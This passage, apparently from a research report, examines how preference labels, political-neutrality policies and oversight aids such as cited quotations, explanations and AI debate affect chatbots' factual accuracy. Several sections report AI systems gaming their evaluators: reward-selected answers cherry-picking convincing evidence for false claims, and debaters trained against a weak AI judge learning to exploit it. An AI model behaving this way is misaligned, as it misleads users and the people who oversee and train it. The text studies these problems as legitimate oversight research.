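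OpenAI does not want models to abstain on sensitive subjects, arguing that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "is itself a form of agenda". An evasive answer can also break this rule, even if everything in it is true. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square and the model describes the square's long history without mentioning the 1989 massacre.

OpenAI's rule about attention doesn't specify how much weight to give a view's acceptance and how much to give the evidence for it. Developers most need that guidance when the two conflict, as they do among Americans who reject the 2020 election result. OpenAI forbids "false neutrality", but only where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective, so somebody must first decide which perspectives are valid. In a separate statement, OpenAI says that on topics with competing viewpoints it aims to help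 users explore several perspectives instead of offering a single answer, but a user who asks who won an election needs a single answer.

The Model Spec's neutrality is also only a default. A business that builds on OpenAI's models can, for example, instruct them to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that users of the product may not know about the instruction.

In August 2025, OpenAI compared people's rankings of answers with those of a model applying the company's Model Spec, and found about 80% agreement. Agreement was high on honesty and objectivity. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. If annotators followed their own views on these subjects, their labels would sometimes train a model to depart from the Model Spec.

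Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls for equal rather than proportionate treatment of opposing political viewpoints, with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". Suppose one user asks for evidence that the 2020 count was accurate and another asks for evidence that it was fraudulent. An honest model has far more to offer the first user, so equal depth would require padding the second answer. Anthropic may not intend the standard to cover claims of fact, and its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists accuracy alongside balance as a requirement for political answers. Neither document makes clear whether accuracy or balance takes priority when the two conflict.

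Both companies mainly check their models' conduct. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each in five versions that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without a valid reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones. None of the five faults concerns factual accuracy, and OpenAI left web search out of the test, so an answer could score well even if it gave the wrong vote count.

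Anthropic also uses a language model to grade pairs of answers to opposing requests. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as a second grader. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

### What the US government asks for

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI. It requires the models agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and be nonpartisan.

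In October 2025, Axios noted in *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* that it was still unclear how companies could comply. That December, the White House budget office told agencies to write the requirements into their contracts and ask suppliers for documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies.

Truthfulness and neutrality may be harder to achieve together than the order implies. A supplier could train a reward model only on facts, as Fulay and colleagues did, and still fail a neutrality test that compares average scores for partisan statements. Adjusting the model until the averages matched would make it less accurate if part of the gap came from true claims, but might do no harm if the gap came from tone or pretraining. A model card would probably not show what had caused the gap.

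Critics can also object that the order is not neutral, because it names one ideology. Its defenders can reply that it restricts only what the government buys, and that a government has good reason to want accurate tools. Developers' interest in neutrality has other sources too. Anthropic, for example, says it has trained Claude for even-handedness since early 2024.

### Audits of chatbots on the news

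Outside organisations tested chatbots in 2026, but their results are hard to compare. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, found factual errors in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first benchmark report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports mixed results. In a separate trial, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months.

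| Test | Questions | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | More than 3,100 about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news | Forum AI's own model, which it built with advice from experts |
| NPR with NewsGuard, which rates news sources | 30 based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact checks |
| Full Fact benchmark | 22, repeated daily for ten weeks | Full Fact's team |
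| Full Fact trial | Claims the charity was about to fact-check | Full Fact's team |

Forum AI counted answers with any factual error, while NPR checked whether an answer rejected one particular falsehood, so the same answer could pass one test and fail the other. In Full Fact's trial, Grok, the chatbot from xAI, correctly said that Keir Starmer had not banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK. It then falsely claimed Mamdani had said the country had lost its moral compass. This answer would probably count as a success under NPR's method and an error under Forum AI's.

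Forum AI also reported that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. If 36% contained a factual error, at least 54% failed only on bias or sources, where the verdict depends more on the grader's standards. Forum AI's grader classified the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as left-leaning and those from Grok as mostly right-leaning. Outsiders would need to check the grader before relying on these results, and Anthropic said it would welcome seeing the underlying data.

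Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. If that is right, annotators who judge news answers by their polish will often prefer the less accurate answer.

NPR's questions came from false stories that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Russia had shelled it, and every chatbot rejected the premise. Not all of the quarter of answers that failed to debunk a story were propaganda. NPR separately counted answers that did not challenge the falsehood at all, and chatbots gave such answers less often than search engines returned only false information. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and that the questions were rare. NPR asked everything in English, which may have made the chatbots'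 results look better. It cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese.

Full Fact's trial comes closest to testing models on a breaking story. Its reporters asked several models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. ChatGPT, Grok and a Gemini model first described a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, but all three gave the correct answer once the fact check was out. Two Gemini models still described a fake Artemis II image of Earth as real after the fact check on it was published. The corrections suggest that chatbots often rely on someone else to check a new claim first, although other news coverage could also have contributed to them.

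The 39 errors don't give an error rate, because Full Fact chose claims it was already investigating and reported only a count of mistakes. OpenAI and Google objected that the charity had used developer access instead of the ordinary consumer products, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date.

The benchmark used more ordinary questions, including some on voter ID and asylum support. None of the models repeated the central misinformation around the more sensitive topics, but they presented outdated information as current and sometimes gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. An annotator in England could easily miss the second mistake if the answer gave England's rules.

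None of these tests isolates the effect of preference labels. A chatbot's false answer about an election might come from old training text, a bad page in its search results, instructions the company added, or a reward model that scored confident answers higher. The auditors tested finished products in which all of these act together. If Forum AI's grading of Grok is accurate, a leftward lean isn't inevitable, but the result doesn't show which of xAI's decisions made the difference. To measure the labels' effect, a developer could train two copies of the same starting model on labels from two different pools of annotators, keep everything else the same, and ask both copies the same election questions.

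## Helping annotators with sources, critiques and debate

A developer can give annotators evidence instead of asking them to find it. The developer can attach quotations from an answer's sources, have a model write an explanation or a critique, or have two models argue for opposite answers. The annotator still chooses, so the label improves only if the extra material makes the true answer easier to recognise than the false one.

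### Quotations that annotators can check

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to use a text-only web browser. The model searched Bing, followed links and copied extracts from pages, then wrote an answer that cited those extracts. Annotators compared two answers at a time, and each comparison took about ten minutes. Under the full procedure, they rated how far they trusted each source, marked how well each claim was supported, and then chose the more useful answer. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. The researchers thought that researching the claims independently would be difficult and subjective, so they did not ask annotators to do it.

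The researchers trained the reward model only on the annotators' final choice in each comparison. For most of the project, annotators could skip everything else in nine comparisons out of ten. Adding some of the other ratings to the training did not significantly improve the reward model's accuracy.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a similar system from DeepMind. It gave each answer with a quotation from a page found through Google, and the software forced the quotation to match the page word for word. Annotators first judged whether the answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable response to the question. They then judged whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

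One comparison in the paper shows that annotators did judge the quotations. The researchers paired the same correct answers from an existing dataset with different passages. 83.5% of the answers passed both tests when the passage was the evidence chosen by the dataset's own annotators, but only 3.5% did when it was a random sentence from the same Wikipedia article. By contrast, the Search Arena voters, whom nobody had asked to check citations, rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

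A reward model can also learn from these judgements. After its first round of fine-tuning, GopherCite's answers to short factual questions passed both tests about 50% of the time. When the reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each question, the chosen answer passed 80% of the time.

Despite this success, GopherCite showed no improvement in truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw false answers. Menick and colleagues explain that a document can support a false claim, for instance if it describes a fictional world. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 on the same test and gave true answers 75% of the time. Nakano and colleagues credit Bing's filtering and their own instructions to prefer reliable sources, whereas GopherCite's developers took no specific steps against untrustworthy pages. The systems also differed in other ways, so this may not fully explain the results.

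### A genuine quotation for a wrong answer

Suppose a user who takes a diuretic asks what dose of lisinopril to start on. A leaflet, invented for this example, reads: "The usual starting dose is 10 mg once a day. Patients who take a diuretic should start on 5 mg." The policy recommends 10 mg and quotes only the first sentence. The quotation is accurate and the source is reputable, so an annotator who knows nothing about diuretics could reasonably mark the answer as supported. But the omitted second sentence shows that the answer is wrong for this user.

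Under GopherCite's instructions, an answer was not supported if the annotator knew it was false. A pharmacist should therefore reject the 10 mg answer, while most other annotators would accept it, so support, like verifiability, depends on the annotator. The reward model could not make up for a lack of expertise, because the researchers deliberately showed it only the quotation from the document.

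Some bad sources are easier to catch than the leaflet, where checking the source's reputation does not help. When asked whether someone who dreams of something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". An annotator who checks where that claim came from can reject it.

Choosing among many answers makes misleading evidence more likely to turn up. WebGPT's best version made 64 attempts at each question and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. If one attempt in 50 found a convincing quotation for a false answer, at least one of 64 independent attempts would do so about 73% of the time. The false answer would still have to outscore the others, but the method ignores how many attempts reached the opposite conclusion. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure encourages models to cherry-pick references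 that annotators will find convincing. They suggest debate as a remedy, with models looking for evidence on both sides.

### Explanations and critiques

A simpler form of help is a written argument that a claim is true or false. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 people in five groups. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false. Other people had written the claims to fool readers, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

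One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia passages per claim, retrieved by a search system. A third saw GPT-3.5's verdict with a short explanation based on the same passages, and a fourth saw both the passages and the explanation. A fifth saw two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other, in effect a critique, arguing that it was false.

People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with one explanation. They took about one minute per claim with an explanation and about two and a half with the passages, so explanations seemed to offer about the same accuracy in less than half the time. But the results were very different depending on whether GPT-3.5's single verdict was correct.

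| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two opposing explanations | 73% | 56% |

People were less accurate with a wrong explanation than with no help. The explanation also pushed them all toward the same error, so a majority vote would not remove it.

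Showing people the passages alongside a wrong explanation did not solve the problem. They spent even longer on each claim than people who had only the passages, but their accuracy was 43%, compared with 54%. With only 16 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the explanation helped.

Two opposing explanations protected people from GPT-3.5's mistakes but also made its correct verdicts less useful. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers for wins, GPT-3.5 generated convincing arguments both for third place and for fifth, which is correct. Based on the percentages in the table, people judge more claims correctly with a single explanation than with two opposing ones if the model is right more than 60% of the time, and more than with the passages if it is right more than about 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right about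 78% of these claims, so people would probably have scored slightly higher by copying every verdict.

Annotators most need help with questions the model often gets wrong, but a single explanation also does the most harm on those questions. If the model explains its own answers, its explanations will probably repeat its mistakes. In their first audit, the DeepFact specialists, who reviewed an AI system's reasons, corrected none of the errors they shared with it.

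When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim false and then listed facts showing that it was true. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which could make their remaining errors harder to spot.

### Debating claims about COVID-19

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. The judge can be an annotator or another model, and the decision can serve as a preference label. The researchers hoped that a lie would be easier to expose than to defend. In the lisinopril example, the opposing model only has to quote the next sentence.

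In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The judges gave an initial verdict, read three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, during which they could ask questions, and then gave a final verdict. A typical session took about 11 minutes. By design, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

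| Judges' beliefs | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

The paper's headline gains of 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptical judges are debate's leads over consultancy, shown in the last column. Debate helped both groups about equally, by about seven points. The leads differ mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptical judges somewhat better. The lead among sceptical judges could be due to chance. One caption in the paper gives it a p-value below 0.01, but the main text gives 0.2, which fits the number of sessions much better.

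Sceptical judges were almost as accurate as mainstream judges before the debates, so many of the claims may have been hard for both groups rather than divisive. The groups could also have been wrong about different claims. Someone's general view of masks, for example, does not show how they think cloth masks compare with surgical ones. The study is probably better evidence about claims beyond a judge's expertise than about claims like the result of the 2020 election, where the belief that divides judges is nearly the same as the claim they are judging.

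When the consultant argued for the truth, judges ended up right about 84% of the time. When it argued for a falsehood, they were right about 37% of the time, down from 61% before the session. These figures are close to the 87% and 35% that Si and colleagues found for single explanations, even though the consultancy sessions used a newer model and a different subject, and let judges ask questions.

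Debate's lead over consultancy therefore depends on how often the consultant is wrong. If judges responded in the same way, a consultant that argued for the truth 70% of the time would leave them about as accurate as debate did, and one that was right more often would leave them more accurate. A consultant that is wrong half the time is a reasonable comparison if the aim is to guard against a misleading model. For routine questions that the model usually gets right, debate may be slower and no more accurate.

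Debate reduced judges' overconfidence compared with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the judge was right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than judges did after consultancy.

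The researchers also used GPT-4o as the judge. With no special instructions, it gave the correct answer after 69.8% of debates, about the same as the human judges' 70.1%. When they gave it personas based on the human judges, including their age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, its accuracy rose to 78.5% if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they did not.

The personas raised GPT-4o's agreement with the human judges only in consultancy, from 52.2% to 64.7%. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges 66.1% of the time with personas and 67.9% without. By comparison, two judges with unrelated mistakes who were right 70% and 78% of the time would agree about 61% of the time. The persona judges were more accurate, but a developer could not rely on them to predict how sceptical annotators would label an answer. GPT-4o may also have already known many of the facts,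 in which case the 78.5% accuracy partly measures that knowledge.

### Debating unfamiliar technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debates on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. One debate, on supersonic flight, concerned US policy in the 1970s. One side correctly said that the government had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights. The other said that the government had only funded research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three short turns for each.

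Among the 92 people who judged the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. They started below 50% because the researchers balanced the sample so that about half held a false general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. A debate that confused everyone into guessing at random would also have raised their accuracy, to about 50%.

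The individual changes show that debate moved people towards the truth rather than leaving them to guess. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one. Only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer switched away from it; if they had guessed, about 19 would have. The group's final accuracy was still modest. Someone who guessed on all 92 questions would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

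Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8% among 80 people, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. This group contained more people with correct general beliefs, so it started with higher accuracy and had less room to improve.

For preference labels, the most important results are those for judges who held the false general belief. The share of them choosing the true answer rose from 20% before debate to 44% after it, so most still chose the false answer. If a developer trained a reward model on their choices alone, debate would cut the false answer's lead in reward from 1.39 to 0.22 without reversing it. In a mixed pool, the true answer would win before debate only if at least 72% of the judges held the correct general belief. After debate, about 22% would be enough. Each of these groups had fewer than 50 people, so the exact shares are uncertain,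 but the calculation suggests that debate could make labels depend much less on whom the developer recruits.

Majority voting increased accuracy further. Carro and colleagues grouped verdicts from people who had read the same debate into threes, and the majority verdict was right 62.5% of the time. But when most of the group held the false general belief, the majority verdict was right only 42% of the time. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another made them more confident but no more accurate.

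The paper's title is too sweeping about AI judges. Among judges that weren't told what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed half of the judges to hold false beliefs, debate significantly improved the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Most of the large models started with high accuracy because they probably knew the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from debate. The human judges began with much less knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show that people are better than AI systems at learning from a debate.

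According to the paper's review of earlier work, debate has helped most reliably when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and less reliably when the judge had the same information as the debaters. This suggests that debate helps mainly by giving judges evidence they lack, and less by changing how they weigh evidence they already have.

Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues trained their models to win debates. RLHF would train them to win if the judge's verdict became the reward, and the debaters might then learn which false arguments people find convincing. In one experiment that Carro and colleagues cite, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

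### Does a correction carry over to related questions?

A debate would be a better use of an annotator's time if it also improved their judgement of related answers. Carro and colleagues tested this by asking 89 people one question before a debate and a different question on the same subject afterwards. For example, someone who had read about US policy on supersonic flight might then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The debaters were instructed to argue consistently with a general position on the subject, which made it easier to connect the two questions.

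Accuracy was 50.6% on the questions asked before the debate and 58.4% on a different set asked afterwards. The paper's introduction says that the benefit of debate "transfers across related subtopics", and gives a p-value of 1.0. This p-value is for a test of whether 58.4% is better than guessing, corrected for the number of tests run. The 95% confidence interval, from 49% to 67%, includes 50%. The rise of 7.9 points is also hard to interpret because the second set of questions may have been easier.

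The researchers also argue that accuracy after debate was nearly the same whether people answered the debated question or a related one. But the confidence interval for that difference runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so debate's effect could carry over fully to related questions or not at all.

A p-value of 1.0 also does not show that corrections fail to carry over. If the true accuracy were 58.4%, a study would need about 270 people to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from guessing, even without correcting for multiple tests. A better design would also give the second question to people who had read a debate on an unrelated subject, to show how many would answer correctly without the relevant debate. Until someone runs such a test, a developer should not assume that one debate will improve an annotator's other labels.

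### When sources and debates cannot help

All these methods work only if evidence exists. No published page says whether the retired schoolteacher taught chemistry for 31 years, so a system that has to quote something may quote a page about another woman with the same name. In a debate, two models could invent equally detailed careers for her. On the first evening after the depot explosion, one debater might argue that a drone strike caused it and the other that a faulty valve did. The best answer that evening was that nobody knew yet, but neither debater would argue for it unless the developer made it one of the two positions. A debate about the origin of COVID-19 can set out the published evidence, but neither side can quote the data that China has not shared.

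Existing evidence helps only if the honest side can find and use it. The human studies made this fairly easy. Rahman and colleagues screened their claims for whether reliable sources could verify them, then gave the debaters relevant references. Si and colleagues' search system found all the evidence needed for 81.5% of their claims. When some evidence was missing, the share of explanations with the right verdict fell from 80% to 68%. An obscure false news story could be much harder to refute, because in a data void an honest debater would have less to quote than a dishonest one. If specialists disagree, both debaters may have good evidence and neither is clearly the honest side, so the judge's verdict may mainly reflect who argued better.

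The judge also has to be willing to change their mind. After debates about COVID-19, judges who started with a wrong answer corrected it 61.5% of the time if their initial confidence was low, and 33.3% of the time if it was high. People who are certain that the 2020 election was stolen may be even harder to persuade, since they already distrust the evidence a debater would quote. Debate might change an annotator's mind about who owns the Falkland Islands, but a developer could not count the change as a correction without a ruling that both governments accept.

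## Changing what is asked and what is rewarded

Quotations and debates give annotators more evidence, but each annotator still makes a single choice, which is used in training as a judgment of everything in the answer. A developer can instead ask a narrower question, weight some annotators more heavily, or stop relying on annotators to judge facts. Each of these changes also affects who decides contested claims.

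### Asking about truth separately

A developer could ask annotators how good each answer about the telegraph cable is and, separately, whether its claims are true, false or impossible for them to judge. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 annotators noticed that the storm story was false, but it still won 64 votes. If the other 80 say they can't tell, the only judgments about the story's truth will be the 20 correct ones. The developer can then use the 64 votes as evidence about style.

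The result depends on how many of the 80 admit they don't know. If 20 of them call the story true because it sounds confident, the verdicts split evenly. If 40 do, the verdicts favour the false story two to one. Separate questions therefore help only if fewer than a quarter of the people who don't know claim that they do. In Resnick and colleagues' news study, annotators hardly ever said they lacked the information to judge. Hosking and colleagues' annotators also let a confident tone influence their separate marks for factual errors.

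People may report doubt more readily if they can still give a verdict. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents a Microsoft Research system that traces unsupported claims in AI-generated text to the step that introduced them. For the test, four freelance annotators compared each of 560 claims about news stories with about ten articles, and one of the researchers compared each claim with the full collection. All five chose a verdict for each claim and could also mark it as uncertain, which carried no penalty according to the instructions. At least one person did so on 44% of the claims, so each person marked at least about 9% on average.

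*AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024) collected similar marks on a larger scale. It turned people's search queries into claims and had annotators judge them against Wikipedia passages. In both studies, agreement was much lower when an annotator had reported uncertainty. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

| | Nobody reported uncertainty | At least one person did |
|---|---|---|
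| VeriTrail | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| AmbiFC, passages with at least five annotations | 0.55 | 0.21 |

AmbiFC's second group also includes passages that an annotator called relevant but inconclusive, so the two columns divide the data slightly differently in the two studies.

These figures are good evidence that annotators can recognise a difficult judgement. They are weaker evidence about unverifiable facts, because annotators in both studies judged only whether a text supported a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson told theirs to ignore anything else they knew, even that Washington is the capital of the United States. An annotator who finds the storm story convincing would not mark it as uncertain, so uncertainty marks would miss the most damaging errors.

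Annotators can also be unsure because a claim is badly worded. One AmbiFC claim is that it is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation. The Wikipedia passage concerns secret recording, so some annotators called the claim refuted and others said that the passage didn't settle it. Adding "secretly" to the claim might remove that disagreement, but consulting a specialist would not. An annotator who can't judge a dose of lisinopril does need a specialist, in this case a pharmacist. A "cannot tell" label is therefore more useful if the annotator also gives a reason.

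### When uncertain annotators leave no label

The simplest way to handle a "cannot tell" response is to leave the item out of training, but this changes what the reward model learns. Suppose a dataset contains 800 easy pairs and 200 hard ones, and annotators give verdicts on 95% of the easy pairs and 20% of the hard ones. The hard pairs' share of the data falls from 20% to 5%. Suppose also that the more confident answer is the true one in 80% of easy pairs but only 40% of hard pairs. Even if every remaining label is correct, the more confident answer wins 78% of the comparisons. The reward model may then favour confidence on hard questions, where the more confident answer is usually wrong.

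AmbiFC shows how such a gap could arise. Passages that nobody marked as uncertain came mostly from the first section of a Wikipedia page, while the uncertain ones came from throughout the page. A developer who kept only the certain items would train mainly on claims that a page's introduction can settle. Glockner and colleagues found that models trained on the ambiguous examples did better on the kinds of wording that annotators disagree about.

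Only one hard pair in five has a label, so the developer could compensate by counting each of those labels five times. This works if the labelled hard pairs resemble the unlabelled ones, but they are probably easier to judge. It also cannot help with kinds of claims that nobody can judge, because there are no labels to count.

For contested claims, leaving out uncertain annotators gives the others more influence. Suppose 30 of 100 annotators are sure claim X is true, 10 are sure it is false and 60 can't tell. The recorded verdicts favour X by three to one, although fewer than a third of the annotators believe it. The most certain annotators determine the result, and in Soprano's data the more confident annotators were less accurate.

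Metropolitansky and Larson included the label "Conflicting evidence with no clear resolution", which suits contested claims better. They told annotators not to resolve a conflict by deciding which article seemed more credible. This label made up only 1.6% of all labels, and hardly any can have become final verdicts, since 74% of the claims ended up as fully supported and 26% as not fully supported. The researcher's label became the final one for 19% of the claims, sometimes because the annotators had not seen the necessary article.

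Another rule treats "cannot tell" as a missing observation instead of a vote. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three professional annotators judge claims in Japanese and copy out the passage behind each verdict. If one annotator found evidence for or against a claim and the other two found too little, that annotator's verdict stood. Under this rule, one annotator who looked up the telegraph cable would outvote two who found nothing, but so would one who misread a source. When one annotator found support and another found a refutation, the researchers used a majority vote, so a contested claim would still be decided by a vote among three people.

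### Giving reliable annotators more weight

A developer who wants a verdict from every annotator can trust some annotators more than others. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. In a test where annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback, the resulting preference models gave more weight to qualities such as factuality than models produced by existing methods did.

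A simple adjustment of this kind multiplies the reward gap by a reliability $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\gamma\,(r_A-r_B)\big)$$

When $\gamma$ is close to zero, the annotator is choosing almost at random, so a single label changes the rewards very little. But if the developer sets $\gamma$ to 0.25 for questions about the cable, and 64% of annotators choose the false story, the reward gap that fits this majority is 0.58/0.25, or about 2.3, which is four times as large as before. The formula treats unreliability as random error, so a clear majority despite the noise implies a very strong preference. If the annotators instead share a preference for confident answers, this version of the adjustment makes the reward model worse. Giving the labels less weight in training would avoid the inflated gap, but the false story would still have the higher reward on this pair.

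The developer also has to estimate reliability. One way is to mix in questions with known answers, as DeepFact did. This measures reliability only on the kinds of claim that have known answers, and accuracy can drop even on a neighbouring topic.

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating annotators' accuracy without known answers. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority verdicts, and estimates how often each annotator disagrees with them. It then recomputes the labels, giving more weight to the annotators who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

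A case with three annotators shows why this can work. Suppose annotator $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, equally often on true and false claims, and that the annotators' errors are independent. Annotators A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$g_{AB}=p_Ap_B+(1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

If $a_i=2p_i-1$, this becomes $2g_{AB}-1=a_Aa_B$. The same holds for the other two pairs, so

$$a_A=\sqrt{\frac{(2g_{AB}-1)(2g_{AC}-1)}{2g_{BC}-1}}$$

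The three agreement rates therefore determine each annotator's accuracy. The negative square root fits equally well and would mean that all three are wrong as often as the positive root implies they are right, so the developer has to assume that most annotators do better than chance.

Suppose A is right 90% of the time, B 70% and C 60%. If their errors are independent, B and C agree on 54% of claims, and the formula recovers all three accuracies. Now suppose that B and C both trust confident answers. They are right as often as before, but they make many of the same mistakes, so they agree on 70% of claims.

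| Annotator | Real accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 68% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 72% |

The standard weight for a verdict is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator is right. With the correct accuracy figures, A outweighs B and C together, but with the distorted figures B outweighs A and C together, so an annotator who is wrong on three claims in ten decides every result. A few claims with known answers would expose the problem if they included confident falsehoods. Without known answers or independent errors, agreement among annotators isn't evidence of accuracy.

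A reliability estimate also leaves out the direction of an annotator's mistakes. Lang and Forré's belief models include it, but only if the developer can find out what the annotator believes.

When annotators are weighted by how well they match known answers, whoever writes the answer key decides contested claims. An annotator who denies the certified result of the 2020 election would lose influence over every other label. This penalty is easy to defend for the election, but much harder to defend for the origin of COVID-19. Under Dawid and Skene's method, the group whose members agree with one another most closely may decide instead.

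*Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) used an earlier version of the AmbiFC data. It resolved disagreements between annotators with MACE, a statistical method related to Dawid and Skene's, and discarded the 5% of annotations that remained most uncertain. Three years later, AmbiFC, by a team with many of the same members, instead kept all the annotations and had models predict how they were distributed. This approach doesn't let a single annotator or algorithm settle a claim, but it gives the developer only the share of annotators who chose each verdict, which isn't the probability that the claim is true.

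### Paying annotators by comparing their reports

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, is meant to reward honest work when nobody has an answer key. Paying annotators whenever their reports match would be a mistake, because it can reward dishonesty. An annotator who knows that the cable failed in 1858, but expects 80% of the others to believe the storm story, would expect to be paid four times as often for calling the story true as for calling it false.

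Peer prediction instead turns each report into a forecast of what another annotator will say, and pays for the accuracy of the forecast. Suppose 20% of reports on similar claims say "false". An annotator who finds an error should expect a second annotator to say "false" more often, in this example 30% of the time, because others can often find the same error. One who finds no error should expect 17.5%. The system scores the forecast matching each report by squared error, as in the Brier score. An annotator who has found an error gets an average error of 0.210 for an honest report and 0.226 for a dishonest one, so honesty earns slightly more.

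The advantage disappears if the annotator knows that many others share a false belief. Suppose the annotator has found the truth about the cable but thinks only 5% of colleagues will reject the storm story. If the annotator reports honestly, the forecast entered is still 30%, and the average error is now 0.110. If the annotator calls the story true, the forecast is 17.5% and the error falls to 0.063, so the payment rewards the annotator for repeating what the others believe.

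Annotators could also all judge by tone without planning to cheat. Everyone can see the tone, so their reports would match closely and take seconds to write. An annotator who spent ten minutes on research would earn less per hour and might match the others less often.

One variation has annotators give their own answer and predict how others will answer, then selects the answer that is more popular than predicted. If 36% choose the true answer about the cable and the average prediction was 20%, that answer is selected despite being in the minority. This can recover a fact known to a few people who realise that most others are wrong. On a contested claim, the result would depend partly on how much each side underestimates the other's numbers, which has nothing to do with the evidence.

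### Letting software check the claims

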